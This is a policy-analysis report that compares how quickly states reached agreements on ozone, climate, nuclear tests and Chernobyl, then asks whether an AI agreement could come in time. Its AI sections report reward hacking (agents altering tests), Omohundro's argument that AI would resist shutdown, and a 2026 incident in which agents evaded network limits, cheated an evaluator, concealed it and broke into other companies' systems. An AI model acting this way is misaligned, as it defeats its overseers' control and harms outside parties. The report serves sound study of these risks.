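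Sunstein replies that the numbers need not be right, because governments act on what they believe. This makes the theory harder to test, since politicians who already disliked Kyoto could choose the estimate that supported them. But there is direct evidence that a cost-benefit calculation mattered for ozone. In 1987 the White House budget office and the Environmental Protection Agency disagreed about how strict the controls should be. Benedick wrote that a study by the president's economic advisers helped to end the deadlock, because it found that the benefits of preventing skin cancer far outweighed the costs.

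Sunstein wrongly predicted that most European Union members would miss their Kyoto targets. Emissions figures for 2003 supported the prediction. Spain's emissions, for example, were 41.7% above their 1990 level, although its limit was 15% above. But every country that stayed in the protocol for its first period met its target, helped by the recession after 2008 and the option of buying allowances. Self-interest may therefore predict which treaties governments join better than it predicts whether they comply.

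### Why ozone was easier than climate

The two problems look alike. Both involve long-lived gases that build up worldwide, so no country can solve either problem alone. In both cases, scientists spoke out publicly and industries lobbied against limits.

Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that the most important difference between the two problems was who would suffer. Rich countries at high latitudes produced most of the CFCs and expected much of the harm, so they had good reason to act. Rich countries have also produced a large share of greenhouse gases, but the worst effects of warming will probably fall on poorer countries nearer the equator. Ozone protection was cheap enough for rich countries to help pay for substitutes elsewhere, whereas poor countries threatened by climate change cannot pay rich ones to cut their emissions.

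The two treaties also differed in enforcement. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a company could gain little by moving production to one of them. Kyoto had no trade penalties. Barrett gives this difference more weight than Sunstein does. The trade restrictions may have mattered more for keeping countries in the ozone treaty than for getting it signed, because the United States wanted controls anyway.

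The harm from ozone loss was also easier to imagine. Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss* reports on a meeting where ozone and climate scientists concluded that the ozone treaty could not be a model for action on climate. Susan Solomon said people had understood that a thinner ozone layer would mean more skin cancer in their own lifetimes. According to Legal Planet, timing was probably not the difference, since most of those cancers also lay in the future. It suggests instead that almost everyone in a rich country knows someone who has died of cancer, while few know anyone who has died because of rising seas.

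National interests also help to explain acid rain. West Germany switched from opposing emission cuts to supporting them once it thought its own forests were dying, while Britain, whose sulphur mostly blew towards other countries, stayed out of the first protocol. Pandemics are the main exception. COVID-19 cost almost every country far more than better preparation would have, yet governments had put off much of it for years and still haven't finished the Pandemic Agreement. Politicians have to spend money on prevention now, and voters may never notice the benefit.

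### How many states have to agree

Every extra state whose consent a treaty needs is another chance for someone to refuse. Suppose each state has a 98% chance of accepting a treaty, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is:

3 states: 0.98³ ≈ 94%

44 states: 0.98⁴⁴ ≈ 41%

These numbers are only an illustration, because real governments watch one another, but they match the history of nuclear testing fairly well. The 1963 treaty needed ratification by three states and took effect in 66 days. The complete ban of 1996 needs ratification by 44 states and is still not in force, because nine of them have not ratified it.

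Agreements between fewer states do not always come sooner. Only the United States and Canada had to agree on acid rain in North America, but they signed their agreement almost six years after 21 countries had signed the Helsinki Protocol. With only two parties, one reluctant government was enough to prevent any deal. The Paris Agreement shows that a treaty for nearly the whole world can enter into force in under a year if it requires little of its members and no single country can block it.

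Grundmann seems to overstate the case in saying that developing countries did not play a role in the ozone treaty, which would have made agreement simpler. More than half of the 60 or so countries at the Montreal meeting were developing ones. India and China argued there that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used over 90% of the CFCs. Both joined the treaty only after governments agreed on a fund to help with the costs.

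### Checking that others comply

The test ban is again the best example, since the talks succeeded once negotiators left out the underground tests that would have required inspections.

For climate change, verification explains much less. Anyone can estimate a country's fossil fuel emissions fairly well from how much coal, oil and gas it burns. The US Senate objected to Kyoto because of its cost and its exemptions for developing countries, and fear of secret emissions had little to do with it. The Montreal Protocol relied mainly on countries' own reports, and scientists needed several years to detect the illegal CFC-11. Verification therefore seems to matter most when one side's cheating would directly endanger the other, as with weapons.

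Five cases are too few to separate these causes cleanly. Five causes, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations don't appear among them. Ozone had few producers, likely substitutes and large benefits for the most powerful country, and any one of these might have been enough. Low cost can also result from the negotiations. Governments often weaken a text until they can accept it, as they did with the climate convention, and then sign it quickly.

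### Chernobyl: 153 days

Governments can move much faster than any of the five records suggests:

| Event | Response | Days after the event | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl accident, 26 April 1986 | Convention on early notification, 26 September 1986 | 153 | Yes, from day 184 |
| Collapse of the Soviet coup, 21 August 1991 | Nuclear withdrawals announced by Bush, 27 September, and Gorbachev, 5 October | 37 and 45 | No |
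| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Security Council Resolution 1373, 28 September 2001 | 17 | Yes, at once |

After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to have a treaty drafted. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and finished two draft treaties by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). One required countries to report nuclear accidents, and the other covered emergency assistance. The agency's members adopted both on 26 September.

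The drafters had earlier work to build on. OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) recounts that governments had worked on an assistance treaty in the 1960s and given up. Interest revived after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in the United States in March 1979. But experts thought a binding treaty would take too long, so the IAEA issued voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985. The notification convention came seven and a half years after Three Mile Island.

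The text also made entry into force very easy. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) needed the consent of only three states, which they could give by signature alone, and then a 30-day wait. It entered into force on 27 October, 31 days after it opened for signature. The assistance convention followed in February 1987.

The notification convention requires very little, though. A country must promptly tell others about an accident whose radiation could cross a border and affect their safety, and share what it knows about the cause and the likely spread. Each country judges for itself whether a release is serious enough to report, and some governments worried that this would allow another delay like the one at Chernobyl. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional, because countries with nuclear weapons did not want to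 reveal military information. The convention also does nothing to make reactors safer. Governments adopted a binding convention on reactor safety in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl.

### Bush and Gorbachev: eight days apart

In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed within three days, but American officials worried about who would control the thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread across the Soviet Union. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later.

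Formal arms control took far longer. The two countries began negotiating START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1982. They signed it in July 1991, and it entered into force in December 1994. By contrast, Bush reported in July 1992, nine months after the first announcement, that the United States had finished its withdrawals.

But neither country was legally obliged to carry out the pledges, so they do not count as binding action. The pledges included no inspections, and the United States later accused Russia of not fully keeping them. Both presidents also gave up weapons that their armed forces needed less as the Cold War ended. Still, the case shows that states can sometimes make large changes in behaviour without waiting for a treaty, if both leaders want the change and can order it themselves.

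### Resolution 1373: 17 days

The United Nations Security Council can impose duties on every UN member when it finds a threat to international peace. It did so in Resolution 1373, seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The resolution required all states to freeze terrorists' money, make financing them a crime and deny them safe haven (United Nations, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution*, 2001). The Council also asked governments to report on their progress within 90 days.

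The official record of the UN Security Council's *4385th meeting* (2001) shows that it lasted five minutes, from 9.55 to 10 p.m. All 15 members voted, without debate, for a text they had already agreed on in private. They had taken much of it from a 1999 convention on the financing of terrorism, which only four states had ratified before the attacks. The United States was not one of them. In effect, the Council imposed parts of a treaty that was not yet in force on all countries, including those that had chosen not to join it.

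The resolution does not define terrorism. Governments had argued about a definition for decades, so omitting one made the resolution easier to adopt, but it also left each government to decide whom the new laws should cover. A government could use them against peaceful opponents and say it was complying.

### Legal shortcuts

Several legal devices help governments to avoid the usual wait for signatures and ratification. Each of them gives something up in exchange.

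**Provisional application**, which the notification convention allowed from the day a state signed, can last for decades. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. But a state can usually stop applying a treaty provisionally at short notice.

**Adjustments** under the Montreal Protocol let its members tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. If members can't reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that meets further conditions. The decision binds every member without fresh ratification, whereas adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which must be ratified. The London meeting of June 1990 used both methods, which allows a rare direct comparison. The adjustment, which sped up the phase-out of CFCs, took effect after about eight months, and the amendment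 after more than two years. In exchange for this speed, a parliament that ratifies the protocol accepts that other countries may later help tighten its country's limits.

WHO's health regulations bind every member that does not **opt out** in time. The 2005 revision was still not especially quick, coming into force just over two years after its adoption. The main advantage was that it came into force for nearly every country at once, whereas WHO's tobacco convention began with only 40. Governments can still refuse, as eleven did with the 2024 amendments.

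**Security Council decisions** are the fastest of the four. They need nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto them. They bind countries without parliamentary approval, although many governments need new laws to carry them out.

### The price of speed

The fast agreements depended on years of earlier work that the day counts leave out. The IAEA was almost 30 years old when Chernobyl exploded, and it had guidelines ready. Governments could speed up the CFC phase-out in 1990 only because they had spent years negotiating the protocol that allowed it. For a danger with no treaty and no suitable organisation, the better comparison may be how long governments took to create the ones used in these cases.

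Many of the binding instruments that were adopted quickly require little of states, but not all. The notification convention mainly requires countries to share information, and the test ban that negotiators finished in ten days in July 1963 left out the tests they could not agree on. Resolution 1373 was adopted quickly and required a lot, but the great powers already wanted most of what it required, and much of the burden of new laws and controls fell on countries that had no vote.

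The Council has rarely used this power since. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, notes that the Council's earlier measures had dealt with particular conflicts, while Resolution 1373 set general rules for all states. In 2004 the Council set similar rules in Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. Sijie Wang, a legal scholar in Shanghai, finds that the Council has largely avoided such resolutions over the past decade and argues that changes in world politics have made it impossible to expand the practice.

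The veto also limits which dangers the Council can deal with, since the Council cannot bind a permanent member that objects. It can act quickly against terrorists because no permanent member openly defends them. But the five countries known to have tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere are the same five that now hold vetoes, so any one of them could block a resolution against such tests.

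## What warnings about misaligned AI have been given, and what have states agreed so far?

In June 2016, AI researchers explained how ordinary machine learning could produce systems with goals that nobody intended. A United Nations scientific panel endorsed this concern in September 2026. These are probably the best dates for the first warning and the consensus warning, though both are more disputable than the dates for ozone or fallout. States have not agreed on any binding rule aimed at misaligned AI. A treaty on AI and human rights still has too few ratifications to take effect, and the declarations governments have signed are voluntary.

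### Candidates for the first warning

In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* about machines that act too fast for people to intervene. If someone gave such a machine a purpose that was not quite what they wanted, they might find out too late to stop it. Wiener's article describes a harm and a mechanism, so it is the first warning if the dating rules are read literally. But no machine in 1960 came close to posing this danger, so officials had nothing to regulate.

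The computer scientist Steve Omohundro took the argument further in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), though he was still reasoning about machines that did not exist. A system with almost any goal, even winning at chess, is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, gathers resources and prevents people from changing the goal. It would therefore have a reason to resist being switched off, even if nobody had designed it to.

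*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, dealt with machine learning as companies already practised it. Developers often can't specify exactly what they want, so they train a system to maximise a score that approximates it. For example, a programming agent scored by how many software tests its code passes can raise its score by fixing the code or by altering the tests. If altering the tests is easier and nobody notices, training reinforces this form of cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

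June 2016 is the best date for the first warning because "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published that month, described a flaw in a technology that companies were already using, much as Molina and Rowland did with CFCs. But it concentrated on fairly modest accidents and set the most extreme scenarios aside. A reader who counts only warnings of catastrophe would choose 2008.

The most famous warning came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement drew attention because of who signed it, but it did not explain how AI could cause extinction, so it does not qualify as a first warning.

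| Candidate | Date | Years to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **First warning** | | |
| Wiener's article | May 1960 | 66.6 |
| Omohundro's paper | March 2008 | 18.8 |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | June 2016 | 10.5 |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | 3.5 |
| **Consensus warning** | | |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 3.1 |
| First International AI Safety Report | January 2025 | 1.9 |
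| Second International AI Safety Report | February 2026 | 0.8 |
| UN panel's preliminary report | July 2026 | 0.4 |
| UN panel's brief | September 2026 | 0.2 |

### When did an official body endorse it?

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. It recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through unintended problems in controlling it. Diplomats wrote the declaration before any official body had assessed the evidence.

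The summit led to such an assessment, the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition, in January 2025, treated loss of control as a possible future danger that the systems of the time could not cause. It said expert opinion varied "greatly", according to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. Some experts thought loss of control implausible and others likely.

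By the second edition, in February 2026, companies were widely using AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that Bengio singled out the rapid rise of these agents as a new risk, because they can work for long periods, with less human oversight and with access to passwords and the internet. The United Nations Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has also warned, in a brief published by United Nations University, that deception by AI systems can lead to loss of control.

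The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), the panel's preliminary report warned that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions, and that evidence of disobedience was accumulating. The report also concluded that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to beSpacific's *UN*.

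The panel's brief of 21 September 2026 is the strongest candidate for the consensus warning because it linked the theory to the behaviour of real systems. Counting from the preliminary report instead would add less than three months to each interval, and counting from the January 2025 report would add 1.7 years.

These endorsements are less independent than they look, because Bengio signed the 2023 statement, chairs the safety reports and co-chairs the UN panel. Odén helped write the Swedish study of 1972, which counted against using it as the consensus warning on acid rain. The same doubt applies here, but less strongly, since the panel has 40 members from all regions. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but they have no say over the UN panel's findings. This protects the panel from political pressure but makes its conclusions easier to ignore.

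### The Hugging Face incident and the panel's brief

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. According to the panel's page on its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the agents got around network restrictions and communicated between test runs that should have been separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not know about the break-in for several days.

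OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably steer, limit or halt an autonomous AI system. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in this incident. People stopped the agents, but the panel found that this did not guarantee they could control more capable ones.

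The panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. More capable agents may also understand their safeguards and plan ways around them. The panel added that failures can cross borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

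The panel did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing. It also did not treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. It described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adapt, but made no recommendations.

Unlike most of the older warnings, this one contains no numbers. The US National Academy of Sciences gave rough estimates of ozone loss and global warming, which officials could use to compare the harm with the cost of preventing it. Nobody can make a similar comparison from the panel's brief.

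### Those who dispute the warning

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel blamed the model for OpenAI's failures. In their view, the model did what OpenAI had built it to do. They argue that agents will take harmful shortcuts if developers give them a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforce the rules. They also object to treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of its motives, because a language model produces whatever text is plausible given its training and input.

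*OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other researchers found the attack itself unimpressive, calling it noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. The panel partly agrees, since it also faulted basic security.

But poor security doesn't rule out misalignment. The agents fit the definition of misaligned AI, whether or not they have anything like human motives, because OpenAI presumably did not intend them to break into another company. The objection is stronger on the question of remedy. If ordinary corporate negligence explains the incident, courts can make companies pay for the damage, and governments may not need a treaty. The panel, whom Tucker and colleagues quote, replies that applying liability law to advanced AI raises hard questions about causation and reasonable care, and that some losses may be too large for one company to cover.

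Tucker and colleagues also suspect that companies benefit from describing failed tests as startling machine behaviour, because it makes their products seem powerful. In the ozone case, by contrast, DuPont at first dismissed the danger of its own product. A company's admission that its product is dangerous would normally be more believable than a denial, but it is less believable when it also serves as good advertising.

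The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, leaving time to adapt, and that catastrophic misalignment is a highly speculative risk. The 2026 incident makes it harder to dismiss misalignment as something that happens only in laboratories. But people stopped the break-in, which was far less serious than a catastrophe, and the panel itself acknowledged that some experts consider human extinction highly unlikely.

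### A treaty on human rights

The table lists the main international texts on AI, including a mandate for talks on autonomous weapons.

| Text | Date | United States | China | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | Signed, not ratified | No | Not yet in force |
| Call for Control | September 2026 | Not among first signatories | Not among first signatories | No |
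| US–China incident channel | September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Announced at a summit, not as a treaty |
| Paris Declaration | November 2026 | No | No | No |
| Autonomous weapons mandate | November 2026 | Yes | Yes | No limits agreed |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted the first international treaty on AI on 17 May 2024 (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The treaty opened for signature that September. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

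The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to a legal commentary, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The wait has lasted just over two years so far, which is not unusual for a framework convention. The Vienna Convention on ozone took three and a half years to enter into force.

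The convention would do little about misaligned AI even if it were in force. It requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Governments must apply the convention to public authorities, but for private companies they can choose "other appropriate measures" instead. Norway and the European Union have said they will apply its principles to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures.

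The convention also excludes national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and leaves out most research on unreleased systems. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal training and testing, and OpenAI attributes it mainly to a model that only its own staff could use. The research exemption does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights, so a lawyer might argue that the convention would apply to such an incident, but its drafters clearly had other problems in mind.

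It makes more sense not to count this treaty as the first binding duty, since it addresses a different danger. Counting it would mean that governments acted two years before the consensus warning. But the treaty allows later instruments on specific issues, so governments could in principle add a protocol on loss of control.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

On the day the UN panel released its brief, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Frontier models are the most capable ones. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification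 and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but none of the five permanent members of the Security Council. The text creates no obligations.

Britain and France did sign the next text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone joined them on 9 November. Google and Meta did not sign, but nine other companies did: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

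The Paris Declaration mentions misalignment and loss of control. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results. Developers promise to install ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use", which is where the Hugging Face incident began. Policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

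The declaration is almost certainly not binding under international law, although it repeatedly uses the word "commit". The Dutch government calls it a diplomatic statement. It has no ratification procedure or date of entry into force, and half of its signatories are companies, which cannot be parties to a treaty between states. It may still change what the companies do, as voluntary guidelines on trade in chemicals did before governments turned them into a treaty.

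The declarations have become more specific since Bletchley in 2023. But the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, signed the vague Bletchley declaration and did not sign the more detailed one of 2026.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have dealt with each other directly instead. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts saw the new working groups as useful, but the summit produced no major breakthrough.

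An earlier understanding between the two countries covered only nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use them, but this was a political commitment rather than a treaty.

The US government opposes global rules on AI. When Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

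China says it wants international cooperation on AI, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. It is hard to know how much China would accept in practice, because it can support global rules with little risk of being bound by them while the United States opposes them. The Soviet Union similarly proposed an end to nuclear tests in 1955, years before the two sides in the Cold War could agree on how to check compliance.

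### Autonomous weapons

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Armies build these weapons on purpose, so the danger is different from that of misaligned AI, but the talks are a useful test of whether states will accept binding limits on AI.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules at a conference in Geneva in November 2026, but the conference worked by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold, who writes for an outlet of the advocacy group Lex International, describes the last night. Supporters first wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. To win over Russia and the United States, they accepted an "instrument" whose legal force was left open. Russia reportedly still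 objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases had been removed by 3.30 in the morning.

The conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. Brazil's ambassador, who had wanted negotiations, said that "diplomats are very slow". Løvold thinks supporters will now have to look for another forum, as supporters of the complete nuclear test ban did in 1996 when they took their text to the General Assembly.

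### Which stage is this?

AI is now at about the stage that ozone had reached in the late 1970s. An official body has endorsed the warning and some governments have rules of their own, such as the European Union's AI Act, but treaty negotiations on the danger have not begun. This stage lasted just over two years for nuclear tests, just over five for ozone and about twelve for climate change. The warning about AI took about ten years to receive official endorsement, roughly as long as the one about acid rain.

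The nuclear case is a closer match in that leaders called for action soon after an incident. The Castle Bravo test harmed people in March 1954, and Nehru called for a halt to testing a month later, but formal talks did not open until October 1958. World leaders issued the Call for Control about two months after the Hugging Face incident became public. That incident did far less visible harm than Bravo, which may make it easier for governments to put off negotiations.

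The US–China channel is more like the notification convention that followed Chernobyl than like the 1963 test ban. It could help the two governments respond to an accident, but it does not limit what either country's companies may build.

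## Would an agreement come before a fast-moving AI threat did its harm?

An agreement would probably come too late if the shortest current forecasts of AI progress are right. In 2023 Oliver Guest estimated that the United States and China would need about four years to get from broad alarm about AI to a signed agreement. Some prominent forecasters now expect AI systems to take over AI research in 2027. The chance of signing in time would be roughly one in four if states had about two years to respond, and roughly three in four if they had eight. Even a signed agreement might not be enough, because in one economic model a pause in AI development gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts.

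### Four years from alarm to signature

Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, made this estimate in *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*. The agreement would forbid companies and governments from training AI systems that were likely to be both powerful and misaligned. Inspectors and monitoring features built into chips would check compliance, and members might also keep advanced chips from countries outside the agreement. Guest thought governments would accept such burdens only once policymakers, and probably the public, were extremely worried.

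Guest started from how long past agreements took, using five groups with different weights:

| Past agreements | Weight | Mean time (years) | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties on strategic nuclear arms | 10% | 3.4 | Formal negotiations | Signature |
| First agreements on the main categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | Formal negotiations | Signature |
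| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | Country joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Entry into force |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | First written proposal | Signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | First written proposal | Signature |

The weighted average is:

0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2 ≈ 4.5 years

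The safeguards agreements account for 1.9 of these 4.5 years. Every Non-Proliferation Treaty member without nuclear weapons has to make one so that the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect its nuclear sites. Their 9.4 years include ratification and any time when nobody was negotiating. Without these agreements, the average falls to about 3.3 years. One reason to keep them in the average is that they deal with inspections, which would probably be among the hardest parts of an AI agreement.

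The other four groups don't share a starting point either. A first written proposal can come years before formal negotiations. The 1963 test ban took 4.8 years from the start of formal talks, but 9.3 years from Nehru's call for a halt to testing. Guest's forecast starts at a moment of alarm, unlike any of the five groups.

Guest then adjusted the average by judgement to four years, with a 90% interval of two to eight, mainly because fear should make governments hurry. Language models might also help negotiators find compromises. But an agreement could take longer because AI is somewhat harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, and international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War. Frightened governments might even delay on purpose while they learned which restrictions work.

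The four years apply only if both governments negotiate seriously. Guest gave this about a 40% chance, even assuming that policymakers and the public in both countries were alarmed and campaigners were pushing hard. That figure combines a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would agree on what to ask for with a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. Guest also gave a 70% chance that countries would be following the agreement, at least informally, within six months of signing. This looks optimistic given that the Kyoto Protocol took seven years to enter into force, although governments sometimes act before a treaty binds them.

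### The data behind the average

Half the weight in Guest's average comes from data that the political scientist Nicole Simonelli helped to collect. *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006) introduced a database of 170 negotiations on many subjects. It records how long each lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. Before that, researchers had little systematic evidence on how such talks proceed.

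Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, used data on 168 agreements to study what makes negotiations longer. When an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects took less time. An AI agreement might therefore come sooner if the United States or China proposed it than if a United Nations body did. But these organisations may step in mainly on security problems that governments have already found too difficult, in which case who makes the proposal would matter less than it seems.

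The two groups that Guest took from Simonelli's data overlap, because the great-power security agreements are a subset of the multilateral ones. Guest pointed out that such overlaps make the combined figures look more certain than they are. Trade agreements offer a rough check from outside the dataset. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, examined 88 regional trade agreements, which took 28 months on average from the start of talks to their conclusion. That is somewhat faster than Guest's multilateral groups, although Moser and Rose measure from a later starting point.

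All these averages leave out talks that failed. This matters because 42% of the preferential trade negotiations that the United States began between 1980 and 2020 ended without an agreement. The averages therefore show how long successful talks take but not how likely talks are to succeed, and Guest had to estimate the 40% chance of serious talks without any good historical data.

An end date might make an AI agreement quicker to negotiate. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term agreements with one. On this evidence, a three-year pause should be quicker to agree on than a permanent ban. The time saved may be smaller in practice, because governments may be more willing to include end dates when little is at stake.

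### How fast AI might move

The shortest forecasts assume an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce better AI systems. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features two forecasters who disagree about how likely this is before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at 10 to 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

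Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether better software would be enough for very fast progress. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Erdil accepts that automated researchers could use a fixed stock of chips and data more efficiently, but doubts that these improvements would keep leading to further ones for long enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months.

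Other forecasts from November 2026 also have short timelines. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in an interview that there was a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed all three, expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

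*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather keep its AI researchers than employ the world's best human team working without AI. The forecasters relied on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

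These forecasts have moved quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that by spring Kokotajlo's median date for automating coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, at that point gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group expected one in 2027, which would leave diplomats who had planned around the August forecast with about a year less than they expected.

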